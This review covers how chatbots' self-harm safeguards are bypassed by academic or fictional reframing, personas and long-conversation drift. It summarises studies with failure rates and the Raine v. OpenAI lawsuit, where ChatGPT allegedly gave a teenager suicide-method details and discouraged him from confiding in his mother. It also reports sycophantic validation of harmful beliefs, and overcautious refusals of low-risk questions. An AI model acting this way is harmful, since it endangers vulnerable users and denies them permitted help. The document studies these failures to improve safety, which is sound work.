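# Jailbreaking and the reinforcement of harmful narratives in therapeutic chatbot conversations

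## What counts as a jailbreak in an emotional conversation

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that a company builds for any task, from fixing code to planning a holiday. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from a vast body of text how to continue the text it receives. Some developers design and train chatbots specifically for mental-health support. General-purpose chatbots were not designed as a mental-health service, but people confide in them anyway.

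Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on who asks and how. The most solid figure for American adults is probably from the Pew Research Center. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. About half of adults use chatbots, so this is roughly a fifth of users. Other surveys give higher estimates. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists figures from 24% to 47% of adults, all from smaller samples, and "mental health purposes" may cover more than "emotional support" does. Counting messages instead of people gives a far lower figure. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI found about 2% of all ChatGPT messages came from people using it as a therapist or friend. Both kinds of figure can be right, since someone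 may send thousands of messages about work and a few dozen about a divorce.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody about it.

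### The safeguards and where they fail

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a chatbot behaving as intended. Companies use several at once, expecting one to catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes ChatGPT's safeguards and is unusually frank about their gaps.

A chatbot's safeguards come mostly from training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help. But this training only makes some answers more likely and others less likely; it doesn't set fixed rules. An answer that the model would almost never give to a blunt question can become likely when the question is asked in an unusual context or after two hundred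 messages about something else.

System instructions are text that the developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the chatbot's role and limits. A developer can rewrite them in minutes, whereas retraining the model takes longer. Their weakness is that the model processes them as text alongside everything the user types, and only training teaches it to prioritize them. In a long conversation, they also become a very small part of the text the model processes.

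A safety classifier is a separate model that reads messages and flags signs of risk. In ChatGPT, classifiers can block a reply outright, with stronger protection for minors and for people who have not logged in. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some replies had got through because the classifier underestimated their severity. Engineers call this failure to catch a risky conversation a false negative. Missing context can also cause false negatives. As OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains, a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, and a classifier that scores each message separately cannot detect the difference.

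Crisis messages point the person to outside help. ChatGPT refers people to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to a directory of helplines elsewhere. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. It is also unclear how much the messages achieve when they do appear. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel notes in *Chatbot Safety* that in the only study of uptake, about a third of users said they would follow the referral, and nobody verified how many called.

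Human reviewers back up some of the automated layers. In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations to reviewers when users seemed to be planning to harm other people, but did not report self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

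Most of these safeguards began as responses to suicide and self-harm, as OpenAI conceded in 2025. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible. ChatGPT might take this for play and, by exploring the idea with curiosity, "subtly reinforce it".

### Three routes to the same reply

A jailbreak is user input that gets a chatbot to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. The word comes from phones, where it meant removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Insel limits the term to attempts to get past a safeguard by disguising a dangerous question. The difference between an effect and an attempt matters when users are in distress, because they may get past a safeguard without trying to.

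Marek works in an insurance office and has become convinced his colleagues are plotting to get him fired. They held a meeting without him, and a conversation stopped when he walked in. He asks a chatbot to confirm what is going on.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample answer to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, ChatGPT takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests people to contact. Marek's case is harder because colleagues do sometimes plot, so the chatbot cannot rule it out. It can point out that he has described only his own side, offer more ordinary explanations, and ask what someone he trusts thinks. Suppose the chatbot replies this way and Marek finds the reply unsatisfying.

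Marek might next try reframing, which means giving a request a new stated purpose, such as research or fiction, while asking for the same thing. He asks for a short story about an office much like his, in which the hero turns out to be right. In fiction the other characters can be guilty, so the chatbot supplies a plot in convincing detail, with motives. Marek reads it as an account of his own week. This is hard for any safeguard to handle because a novelist could send the same request, and Marek may sincerely want to write the story.

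Alternatively, Marek sets up a persona, a role or character that a user or developer assigns to the chatbot. His is a private investigator who is on his side. He no longer has to disguise any particular question, because the role affects every answer and an investigator in a story is expected to find something. Ordinary settings allow a much milder version of this. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* observes that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style for the chatbot and turn up its warmth. Using these settings is not a jailbreak, but it does change the chatbot's tone from the start of a conversation.

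Some evidence suggests that AI models still have trouble with fiction and roleplay. The research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. In August 2026, it reported that newer models had improved significantly when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

In the last version Marek does neither of these things. Every evening for a month he tells the chatbot about his day, and it sympathises. By the fourth week its replies treat the campaign against him as fact, and it is helping him keep a log. This is called drift, the gradual movement of a long conversation away from intended behaviour without any deliberate attempt to cause it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. A chatbot might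 correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped.

Very long sessions seem to be unusual. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours straight. That is still a lot of teenagers, and the figure would not include Marek, whose evening chats last ten minutes each. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, drift can build up across many short ones.

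Marek's short story and his investigator are jailbreaks if the term is defined by effect rather than intent. Drift fits the term poorly because no single message causes the failure, and a reviewer who read the month's transcript would struggle to mark the point where it went wrong. It makes more sense to call drift a failure of the safeguards with the same result. The label also matters legally, since OpenAI and the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, are in dispute over who got around ChatGPT's safeguards.

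### Why emotional conversation is a hard case

A chatbot that talks to a frightened person has to be warm, or the person leaves. It also has to start from their account of events, because it has no other, and remember what they said yesterday. A good listener does the same, but these habits can reinforce a harmful narrative, which is a story a person holds about themselves or the world that raises their risk. They may believe that they are a burden, that others are persecuting them, or that there is no way out. In Marek's month of evening conversations, the chatbot's warmth makes it the only one that takes him seriously. It accepts his framing and so treats a meeting as a conspiracy, and because it remembers that conclusion, it uses it as evidence the following week.

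Human friends are warm too, but they have needs and opinions of their own. A friend of Marek's would eventually get bored, or might know one of the colleagues. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, reviewed chatbots in light of fifty years of research on close relationships and concluded that chatbots can be responsive in ways people experience as support. But a chatbot makes only superficial requests of its user, so the relationship lacks the negotiation and sacrifice found between partners, and it may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

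Training can make this worse by making models sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. One likely cause is that developers tune models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like agreement. Sycophancy also makes satisfaction a poor measure of quality. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that sycophancy may partly explain this result.

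Maladaptive validation is a narrower term for support that affirms a harmful belief or plan when it should acknowledge only the feeling behind it. Some papers call it toxic empathy. Telling Marek that it hurts to feel shut out is ordinary, useful validation, but telling him that his colleagues have shown who they are is maladaptive. A reply can do both in consecutive sentences and sound equally caring in each. Sycophancy is one cause, but careless wording alone can also lead a reply to affirm the belief along with the feeling. When the user then brings the affirmed belief back as a premise, a loop forms. Researchers have since tried to measure this loop by auditing nine chatbots with simulated users.

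Specialists do not fully agree on which replies are acceptable. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether replies in such conversations were desirable, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Developers therefore have no undisputed answer to train towards, at least in borderline cases.

### The wrong vocabulary

"Jailbreak" is a term from computer security, like "attacker" and "adversarial". There, an attacker breaks into a system to get something, and typically harms someone else. But in an emotional conversation, the supposed attacker is the person who gets hurt. If Marek talks a chatbot into confirming the plot, he goes to work the next morning believing it.

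The usual responses to jailbreaking therefore work poorly in these conversations. Banning an account protects other people from an attacker, but it may take away the only place where a person in distress has talked about it. A flat refusal carries a similar risk. The user may also be a child, and it is hard to see a child as having defeated a safeguard and being responsible for the result. Adults who might step in often don't know what is happening. OpenAI offers alerts to parents, but testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts.

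Developers have partly separated the two ways of thinking. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents benchmarks for mental health, emotional reliance and jailbreak resistance separately, but Marek's short story would belong under at least two of them. The security approach is still useful for testing, because a safeguard that gives way to a thin excuse is weak no matter who offers the excuse, and testers have to look for that weakness deliberately.

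### How many users show signs of risk

Nearly every figure in circulation is based on OpenAI's estimates from October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. Using that number, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first group at 1.2 million people and the second at 560,000.

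OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users above one billion as of September 2026. At the old rate, 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, and it warned when it published the old one that its estimates might change materially.

To get the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what risky conversations look like, had clinicians review the definitions, and used an automated system to find matching conversations in real traffic. When events are rare, even small error rates can badly distort this kind of count. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show the signs, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (these error rates are invented). It would find 135 people, miss 15, and wrongly flag about 1,000. About seven in eight flags would be false, and counting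 flags would overstate the problem more than sevenfold. OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote but gives no error rates for its own system, and outsiders cannot check the count.

There is probably some undercounting too, because the main figure depends on people being explicit. Insel points out that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when clinicians ask. The 0.15% figure measures what people tell ChatGPT in a week, which is very different from what they feel. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which one in five American high-school students had considered attempting suicide. Marek would probably not appear in any of these counts. He has mentioned no wish to die and shows no clear sign of mania, and each message about his fixed suspicion of the people at work looks like an ordinary complaint about the office.

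## Tests of an academic excuse given after a user discloses self-harm

A chatbot's safeguards should work most easily when a user says outright that they want to hurt themselves, because the chatbot has nothing to infer. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025), two researchers at Northeastern University in Boston, tested whether the safeguards still hold when the user later reframes the request, asking for the same information for an academic purpose. They held two scripted conversations with each of six chatbots, one about self-harm and one about suicide, and the user disclosed their intent at the start of each.

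Four of the six chatbots failed on self-harm and two on suicide. ChatGPT on a paid account and Perplexity failed both tests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed only on self-harm. ChatGPT on a free account and a chatbot called Pi passed both and pointed the user to sources of help. (The paper's introduction says that five chatbots failed at least once, but its results show four.)

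The replies on suicide were the most alarming. Both chatbots that failed this test went beyond general facts and tailored information to an individual, and a practising doctor confirmed to the researchers that this information could contribute to a death. ChatGPT also added emojis that a reader could take as cheerful. Schoene and Canca told OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic about their results before publishing them.

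### How much the 2025 test showed

The test showed that this kind of failure was possible in the chatbots of early 2025, but not how common it was. Schoene and Canca wrote the scripts by hand and refined them on several models, so they were looking for wording that worked. They altered it slightly for some chatbots and stopped early with some that kept refusing. They report a single outcome for each chatbot and script, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

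They also acknowledge that they had no quantitative threshold for failure. This matters most for Claude, which said more about self-harm once the academic purpose appeared but named no tools or methods, and raised ethical risks when pressed. This can reasonably be called a failure if a chatbot should say nothing more about self-harm after a user discloses it. If the test is whether the reply could help someone hurt themselves, Claude probably passed, and the number of failures falls to three.

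The gap between paid and free ChatGPT is also hard to interpret. Both accounts started on GPT-4o, but the free account reached its usage limit and the conversation continued on ChatGPT's standard model. The free account's safer result may therefore partly reflect the change of model, rather than better protection for free users. With one reported outcome per script, chance could also explain the gap.

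*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a review of the research, cautiously concludes from the test that safeguards tuned to explicit statements of risk can fail when the framing changes, and that users might change it in much the same way without meaning to deceive. A frightened person who regrets having said too much may well start talking about the subject in general terms.

### Why the excuse outweighed the disclosure

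Schoene and Canca offer two hypotheses, which they could not check because the models are proprietary. The first is that the chatbots had lost track of the disclosure by the time the user gave an academic purpose. Schoene and Canca think this is unlikely, since the chatbots seemed to retain the rest of the conversation. The second is that the chatbots gave the academic purpose more weight than the user's stated intent.

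They consider both inadequate as an approach to safety, because the user never withdrew the first statement. The user in the scripts did not say that they had meant no harm and had been doing research all along, but only gave a new purpose for the same request. A pharmacist who heard both statements would still take the first into account.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a much larger study, offers some evidence on the two hypotheses. It simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 recent chatbots, and examined the reasoning that some of the chatbots write before they reply. When the simulated teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning omitted the sign only 1% of the time, but 30% of the time it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk.

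Identifying the risk did not help much by itself either. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when the plan was complete. All this fits the second hypothesis better than the first, because the information was available to the chatbot but it did not act on it. The evidence is indirect, though, since it comes from newer models in different conversations. Also, a language model did the scoring, and saved reasoning may leave out some of what shaped the reply.

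### The same scripts on newer models

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues repeated the 2025 test on newer models, running each script 100 times. They also tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs four of the six authors. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave safe replies at least 98.9% of the time on both scripts. The paper describes similar results for DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, but its results table for this test covers only Ash and OpenAI's models.

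These percentages are calculated per reply. On the suicide script, GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies out of 1,100, across 100 conversations of eleven turns each. If each unsafe reply came in a different conversation, 12% of the conversations contained a failure. The true figure could be much lower, but the 98.9% safety rate for replies still overstates the share of conversations with no unsafe reply.

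GPT-4o also scored above 99% on both scripts, although paid ChatGPT had failed both in 2025 while running GPT-4o, so newer models cannot explain all of the improvement. Stamatis and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the developer interface rather than the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies. They also kept to a fixed script, whereas Schoene and Canca had adapted theirs to some chatbots. If a chatbot refuses early on, the later messages in a fixed script refer to answers it never gave, which makes it easy to refuse again. GPT-4o also graded the replies, including its own.

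OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since given Transluce access to study how their developer interfaces differ from the apps that most people use. Until researchers measure that difference, results from the developer interfaces are weak evidence of how the apps behave, and vice versa.

### When a single sentence is enough

Stamatis and colleagues ran a second reframing test, in which the newer models did much worse. It uses 30 requests about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and substance use, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The researchers put each request to each model 100 times, first unchanged and then with one added sentence giving a harmless purpose. The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge labelled harmful for two of the three topics.

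| Model | Self-harm and suicide, no purpose given | Self-harm and suicide, harmless purpose | Eating disorders, no purpose given | Eating disorders, harmless purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2 | 10.5 | 40.1 | 54.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7 | 58.1 | 38.1 | 90.7 |
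| Ash | 0.4 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 18.0 |

When the user gave an academic excuse, Kimi K2's rate rose from 12.7% to 58.1% on self-harm and suicide, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 35.1% to 80.0% on eating disorders. Ash had the lowest rates in the table, but its rate on self-harm also rose from almost zero to one reply in ten, so specialised training evidently does not fully protect a chatbot against such an excuse.

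With the excuse, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful replies on self-harm and suicide instead fell slightly, from 29% to 23%. The reason is not clear from the figures alone. A chatbot that is harder to sway with an excuse is not necessarily safer overall. Kimi K2 was far more easily swayed than GPT-5.2, but without the excuse it gave fewer than half as many harmful replies.

Each percentage is based on only ten requests, so it is less precise than it looks. If a model always refuses one request without the excuse and always answers it with the excuse, that request alone changes the figure by ten points. Kimi K2's jump could therefore come from about five requests. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the extra sentence was part of the request or a second message after the model had replied.

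The kind of stated purpose probably matters too. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that presenting a conversation as documentation work changed the behaviour of small open models the most, while an institutional setting had no statistically significant effect.

### Why one test is saturated and the other is not

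A test is saturated when nearly every model gets nearly full marks, so that it no longer separates good models from bad. The 2025 scripts are saturated, at least in the form that Stamatis and colleagues used, but the single-sentence test is not.

The tests' results differ partly because they define failure differently. In the repeat of the 2025 scripts, a reply failed only if it gave enough information to answer the user's original question about harming themselves. In the other test, a reply failed if it contained anything that could enable the behaviour or if it presented the behaviour as normal. A reply that treats disordered eating as an ordinary lifestyle choice would fail under the second definition even if it contained no instructions.

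The scripts also begin with a plain statement of intent, which companies have worked hard to detect. A one-off request with a harmless stated purpose may give the model much less evidence of risk. Developers have probably also focused less on eating disorders and substance use than on suicide.

Developers may also have trained models on the scripts, deliberately or not, because the scripts have been public since 2025. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental-health conversations, keeps its test materials private to prevent this. The leading models still scored above 95 on it for handling combined risk, so training on public tests cannot explain all of the progress. It also cannot explain why models do so badly on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's requests, which are public too.

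### Chatbots in 2026

Schoene and Canca have since run a broader test, covering eight chatbots and 16 conditions. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, most of the chatbots now resisted repeated attempts to jailbreak them on suicide and self-harm. They often failed on other conditions, and the most recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had failure rates of 81% on sensitive mental-health questions. Claude did best overall, though Grok matched its Sonnet model. Some models answered cautiously about gambling or insomnia but freely about eating disorders, which are far more dangerous.

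Two of the findings are directly relevant to the 2025 test. Chatbots were more likely to fail when the researchers hid the user's intent, and posing as a novelist also worked. Claiming to write fiction is a natural alternative to claiming an academic purpose, and fiction also comes up in the dispute between OpenAI and Adam Raine's family.

Mock and colleagues tested what happens after a chatbot has refused. They copied the conversation at the refusal and had the same simulated teenager accept it in one copy, reframe the request in another and apply emotional pressure in a third. Under emotional pressure, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on diagnosing mental-health conditions and 9.7 on medication advice. This design is much stronger than the 2025 one because the conversations are identical up to the teenager's reply. Overall failure rates still varied widely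 between chatbots, from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested framing that came before the disclosure. It gave eight models various kinds of context, then a message disclosing symptoms of depression or anxiety. Models assigned a fictional persona referred the user to a professional or a helpline substantially less often. The study measured referrals, not dangerous information, but it suggests that a role set up in advance can weaken the response to a later disclosure.

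A reply that includes a referral can still be unsafe. InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Transluce's simulations, describes replies that both gave a helpline number and fulfilled the dangerous request. A test that checks only for a helpline number would pass these replies.

### A safety state that persists after disclosure

Schoene and Canca want disclosures of imminent, high-risk intent to activate "child-proof" protections that are much harder to undo than the ones they tested. These disclosures would include intent to harm others, such as plans for a mass shooting. They base this partly on research on impulsive behaviour. Distraction and delay between a thought and an act can be enough for the danger to pass, so a protection may save someone even if a determined user could eventually get around it.

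A system could record the disclosure outside the conversation and apply stricter rules to every later reply, whatever purpose the user gives. Ash has a modest version, which monitors the conversation more closely for up to five turns after its classifier confirms a risk. Nobody appears to have tested the full proposal, but two studies have tested something close to parts of it.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models social-media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. In some runs they told the model what the post expressed. In others they added a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging the disclosure, checking immediate safety and connecting the person with support. The label alone made models more likely to engage but did not reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made them riskier. The protocol consistently reduced both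 refusals and risk. A persistent state that only marks the user as at risk would therefore probably achieve little. It needs to include instructions for responding that go beyond outright refusal.

The study by Mock and colleagues gives an idea of how well standing instructions hold up over many turns. They ran every conversation with and without a system prompt stating that the user was a teenager and setting out safety rules. The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. But emotional pressure still raised failures on mental-health diagnosis by 9.9 points, and chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Standing rules help, but they cannot protect someone whose disclosure the chatbot never recognises. A persistent state would have the same problem, because the chatbot must recognise the disclosure for the state to switch on.

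A persistent state also needs a way to switch off, a problem Schoene and Canca raise but do not settle. Such a state would make each false flag from a classifier last longer. A nursing student who phrases her first question clumsily, for example, could spend the evening unable to revise for an exam. Accepting her explanation at once would bring back the original weakness. A human reviewer could decide whether to switch the state off, but probably not until after that evening.

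### Whether users would learn not to disclose

The most obvious objection is that people would stop telling chatbots the truth. Schoene and Canca raise this objection and call it an "easy cheat-code", since anyone who wants the information can give a false purpose from the start. They do not claim to have a solution, but reply that the problem casts doubt on whether a general-purpose chatbot can be safe for everyone. They later found that chatbots are more likely to fail when users hide their intent, which shows that the loophole is real.

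The objection treats two kinds of people as one. Someone who has planned carefully may hide their intent, and a persistent state will do nothing about that. But the delay might help someone who has already blurted it out late at night. The proposal is mainly for the second kind of person, so the loophole weakens it without making it pointless.

A more worrying possibility is that people who want support will learn that being honest ends the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, invited users who showed signs of suicide risk to continue only 14% of the time. By the seventh turn, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the start. According to the study, this withdrawal may stigmatise people who came to talk. A persistent state that made a chatbot colder would have the same effect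 for longer, which is another reason to restrict dangerous information but keep the conversation open.

### Access by verified role

The other main objection is that strict safeguards will block researchers, writers and clinicians who have good reasons to ask. Schoene and Canca agree that this conflict is inevitable. As one relatively simple response, they suggest giving users roles based on credentials, which would determine what a chatbot provides. Users would then have to prove an academic purpose, whereas the prompts in their test only claimed one.

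Checking credentials would work better for some professions than for others. A hospital could vouch for its psychiatrists and a university for its suicide researchers, but novelists have no licence to show, and neither does someone trying to understand a brother's death. The checks would also mean collecting identity data about people who ask very sensitive questions, which might put off those who most need privacy.

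The harm from blocking people without credentials depends on what the chatbot withholds. Schoene and Canca point out that the information is already available through PubMed and Google Scholar, although not in a personalised, easily digested form. A researcher who cannot get it from a chatbot loses some convenience. So the strictest limits could apply to personalised information about methods, which few writers or academics need, while everyone could still ask about warning signs, statistics or how to help a friend. Chatbots can also be too cautious. Ash, for example, often avoids answering even low-risk factual questions about suicide.

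Verifying users' roles closes part of the loophole that a persistent state leaves open, because falsely claiming a purpose would no longer be enough. But doctors and academics can be suicidal too, and a credential only confirms their job. A system with both protections would have to let a disclosure override the role, and it would again depend on verified professionals being willing to disclose.

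## Adam Raine and the dispute over who got round ChatGPT's safeguards

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose conversations with ChatGPT at one point resembled the scripts in Schoene and Canca's test. He started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, began confiding in it late that autumn, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company.

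Both sides' accounts imply that ChatGPT's safeguards failed. OpenAI says Adam got round them, while his parents blame how OpenAI built the product.

### What his parents allege

Most of the public detail comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in autumn 2025. It gives one side's account and quotes excerpts from thousands of chats.

Adam first asked ChatGPT about geometry, Spanish grammar and medical schools. Then he told it that he was lonely and that his dog and grandmother had recently died. In December he mentioned suicidal thoughts. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

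Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods over several months, sometimes alongside crisis resources, and continued to do so after he told it about several suicide attempts. They also allege that it distanced him from his family. After a difficult talk with his mother, it allegedly told him it was wise not to open up to her about this kind of pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign so someone would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to and offered itself as the place to talk.

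A user giving a false reason for a request might explain why a chatbot gives out dangerous information, but not why it would discourage a boy from talking to his mother.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. In his last weeks, according to the company, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him.

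OpenAI's lawyers also argue that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. They attribute any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. They cite the terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its protective measures. Under the terms, users also accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. The lawyers add that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, passed thorough mental-health testing before its release.

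Together, these points make a serious case. On this account, a general-purpose chatbot repeatedly gave the right advice to a boy who was already at risk, and he got round its safeguards by giving false but ordinary reasons for asking, which a company cannot easily check.

OpenAI also says that the family quoted the chats selectively. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted only part of them to stay sealed.

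Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The evidence in the complaint supports some parts of that reply better than others.

### Who introduced the fictional purpose

In March 2025, according to Edelson PC, Adam asked ChatGPT a question about suicide methods. In its reply, ChatGPT offered to help with accuracy if he was asking for a piece of writing, and to listen if he was asking for personal reasons. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave crisis resources, but it answered in detail after he said the question was for a fictional character.

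On the family's own account, ChatGPT raised the fictional purpose first, and Adam used it as an excuse after it refused a request. His lawyers say ChatGPT taught him how to get round its safeguards. That may be true, but the excerpt doesn't prove it, because he might have thought of the excuse anyway or used it earlier. The full transcripts could probably settle this.

The excerpts also weaken OpenAI's case. By then Adam had told ChatGPT plainly, and more than once, that he was suicidal, so a person who had read those messages would probably not have believed a fictional purpose he gave afterwards. In the final conversation, as quoted in the complaint, he gave no fictional purpose, and ChatGPT's reply indicated that it had understood him. If that excerpt is fair, the safeguards failed on the last night without anyone getting round them.

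Adam's excuse was a reframing, so it counts as a jailbreak if the term is defined by effect. Even then, who is responsible depends on what OpenAI should have expected and designed ChatGPT to handle.

### What OpenAI's monitoring flagged

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, a set of safety classifiers, scored every message and image Adam sent. The firm counts 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that he was 16. The family says none of this led the system to stop a conversation.

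Just over half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so a system that acted only on confident flags would have missed most of them. But even the strictest threshold would still have flagged 23 messages from one teenager, which seems more than enough to justify human review.

The timing of the scores also matters. The lawyers present them as the output of monitoring during the chats, but OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so anyone with the messages could have scored them afterwards. Scores produced during the chats would be evidence of what OpenAI's systems detected while Adam was alive, whereas later scores would show only what the tool could detect.

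Adam uploaded his last photograph hours before his death. It scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the earlier conversations made its meaning clear.

OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, which is compatible with all this. If that count is comparable with the count of flagged messages, there was about one referral for every four flagged messages. A jury might take that as evidence that the safeguard worked, or that OpenAI's product detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

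### How the self-harm rules changed

The amended complaint relies mainly on changes to OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. From July 2022, the company's guidelines listed self-harm as content ChatGPT should refuse. In May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. Its instructions were to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". According to the family, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025, two months before Adam died, and moved it to a section about taking extra care in risky situations.

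The family calls this the removal of a clear ban on discussing suicide, but the 2022 text covered only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which does not obviously include a frightened teenager describing how he feels. The 2025 version still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the worst replies in the complaint would have broken OpenAI's rules under either version.

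Edelson's phrase about programming is therefore partly supported. ChatGPT was following its instructions when it kept talking to Adam about suicide, but not when it gave him dangerous information. The Raine family's lawyers respond that the instructions conflicted, because the model had to keep the conversation going, assume good intentions and avoid enabling harm at the same time. That is plausible, since a model given conflicting instructions will sometimes follow the wrong one.

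Edelson PC also says that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language rose tenfold. The timing fits the February change, but it fits equally well with Adam's condition getting worse. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so a new version does not necessarily change the chatbot on the day it comes out.

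### Whether ChatGPT is a product

The family's first two claims are for strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. These claims apply only to products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

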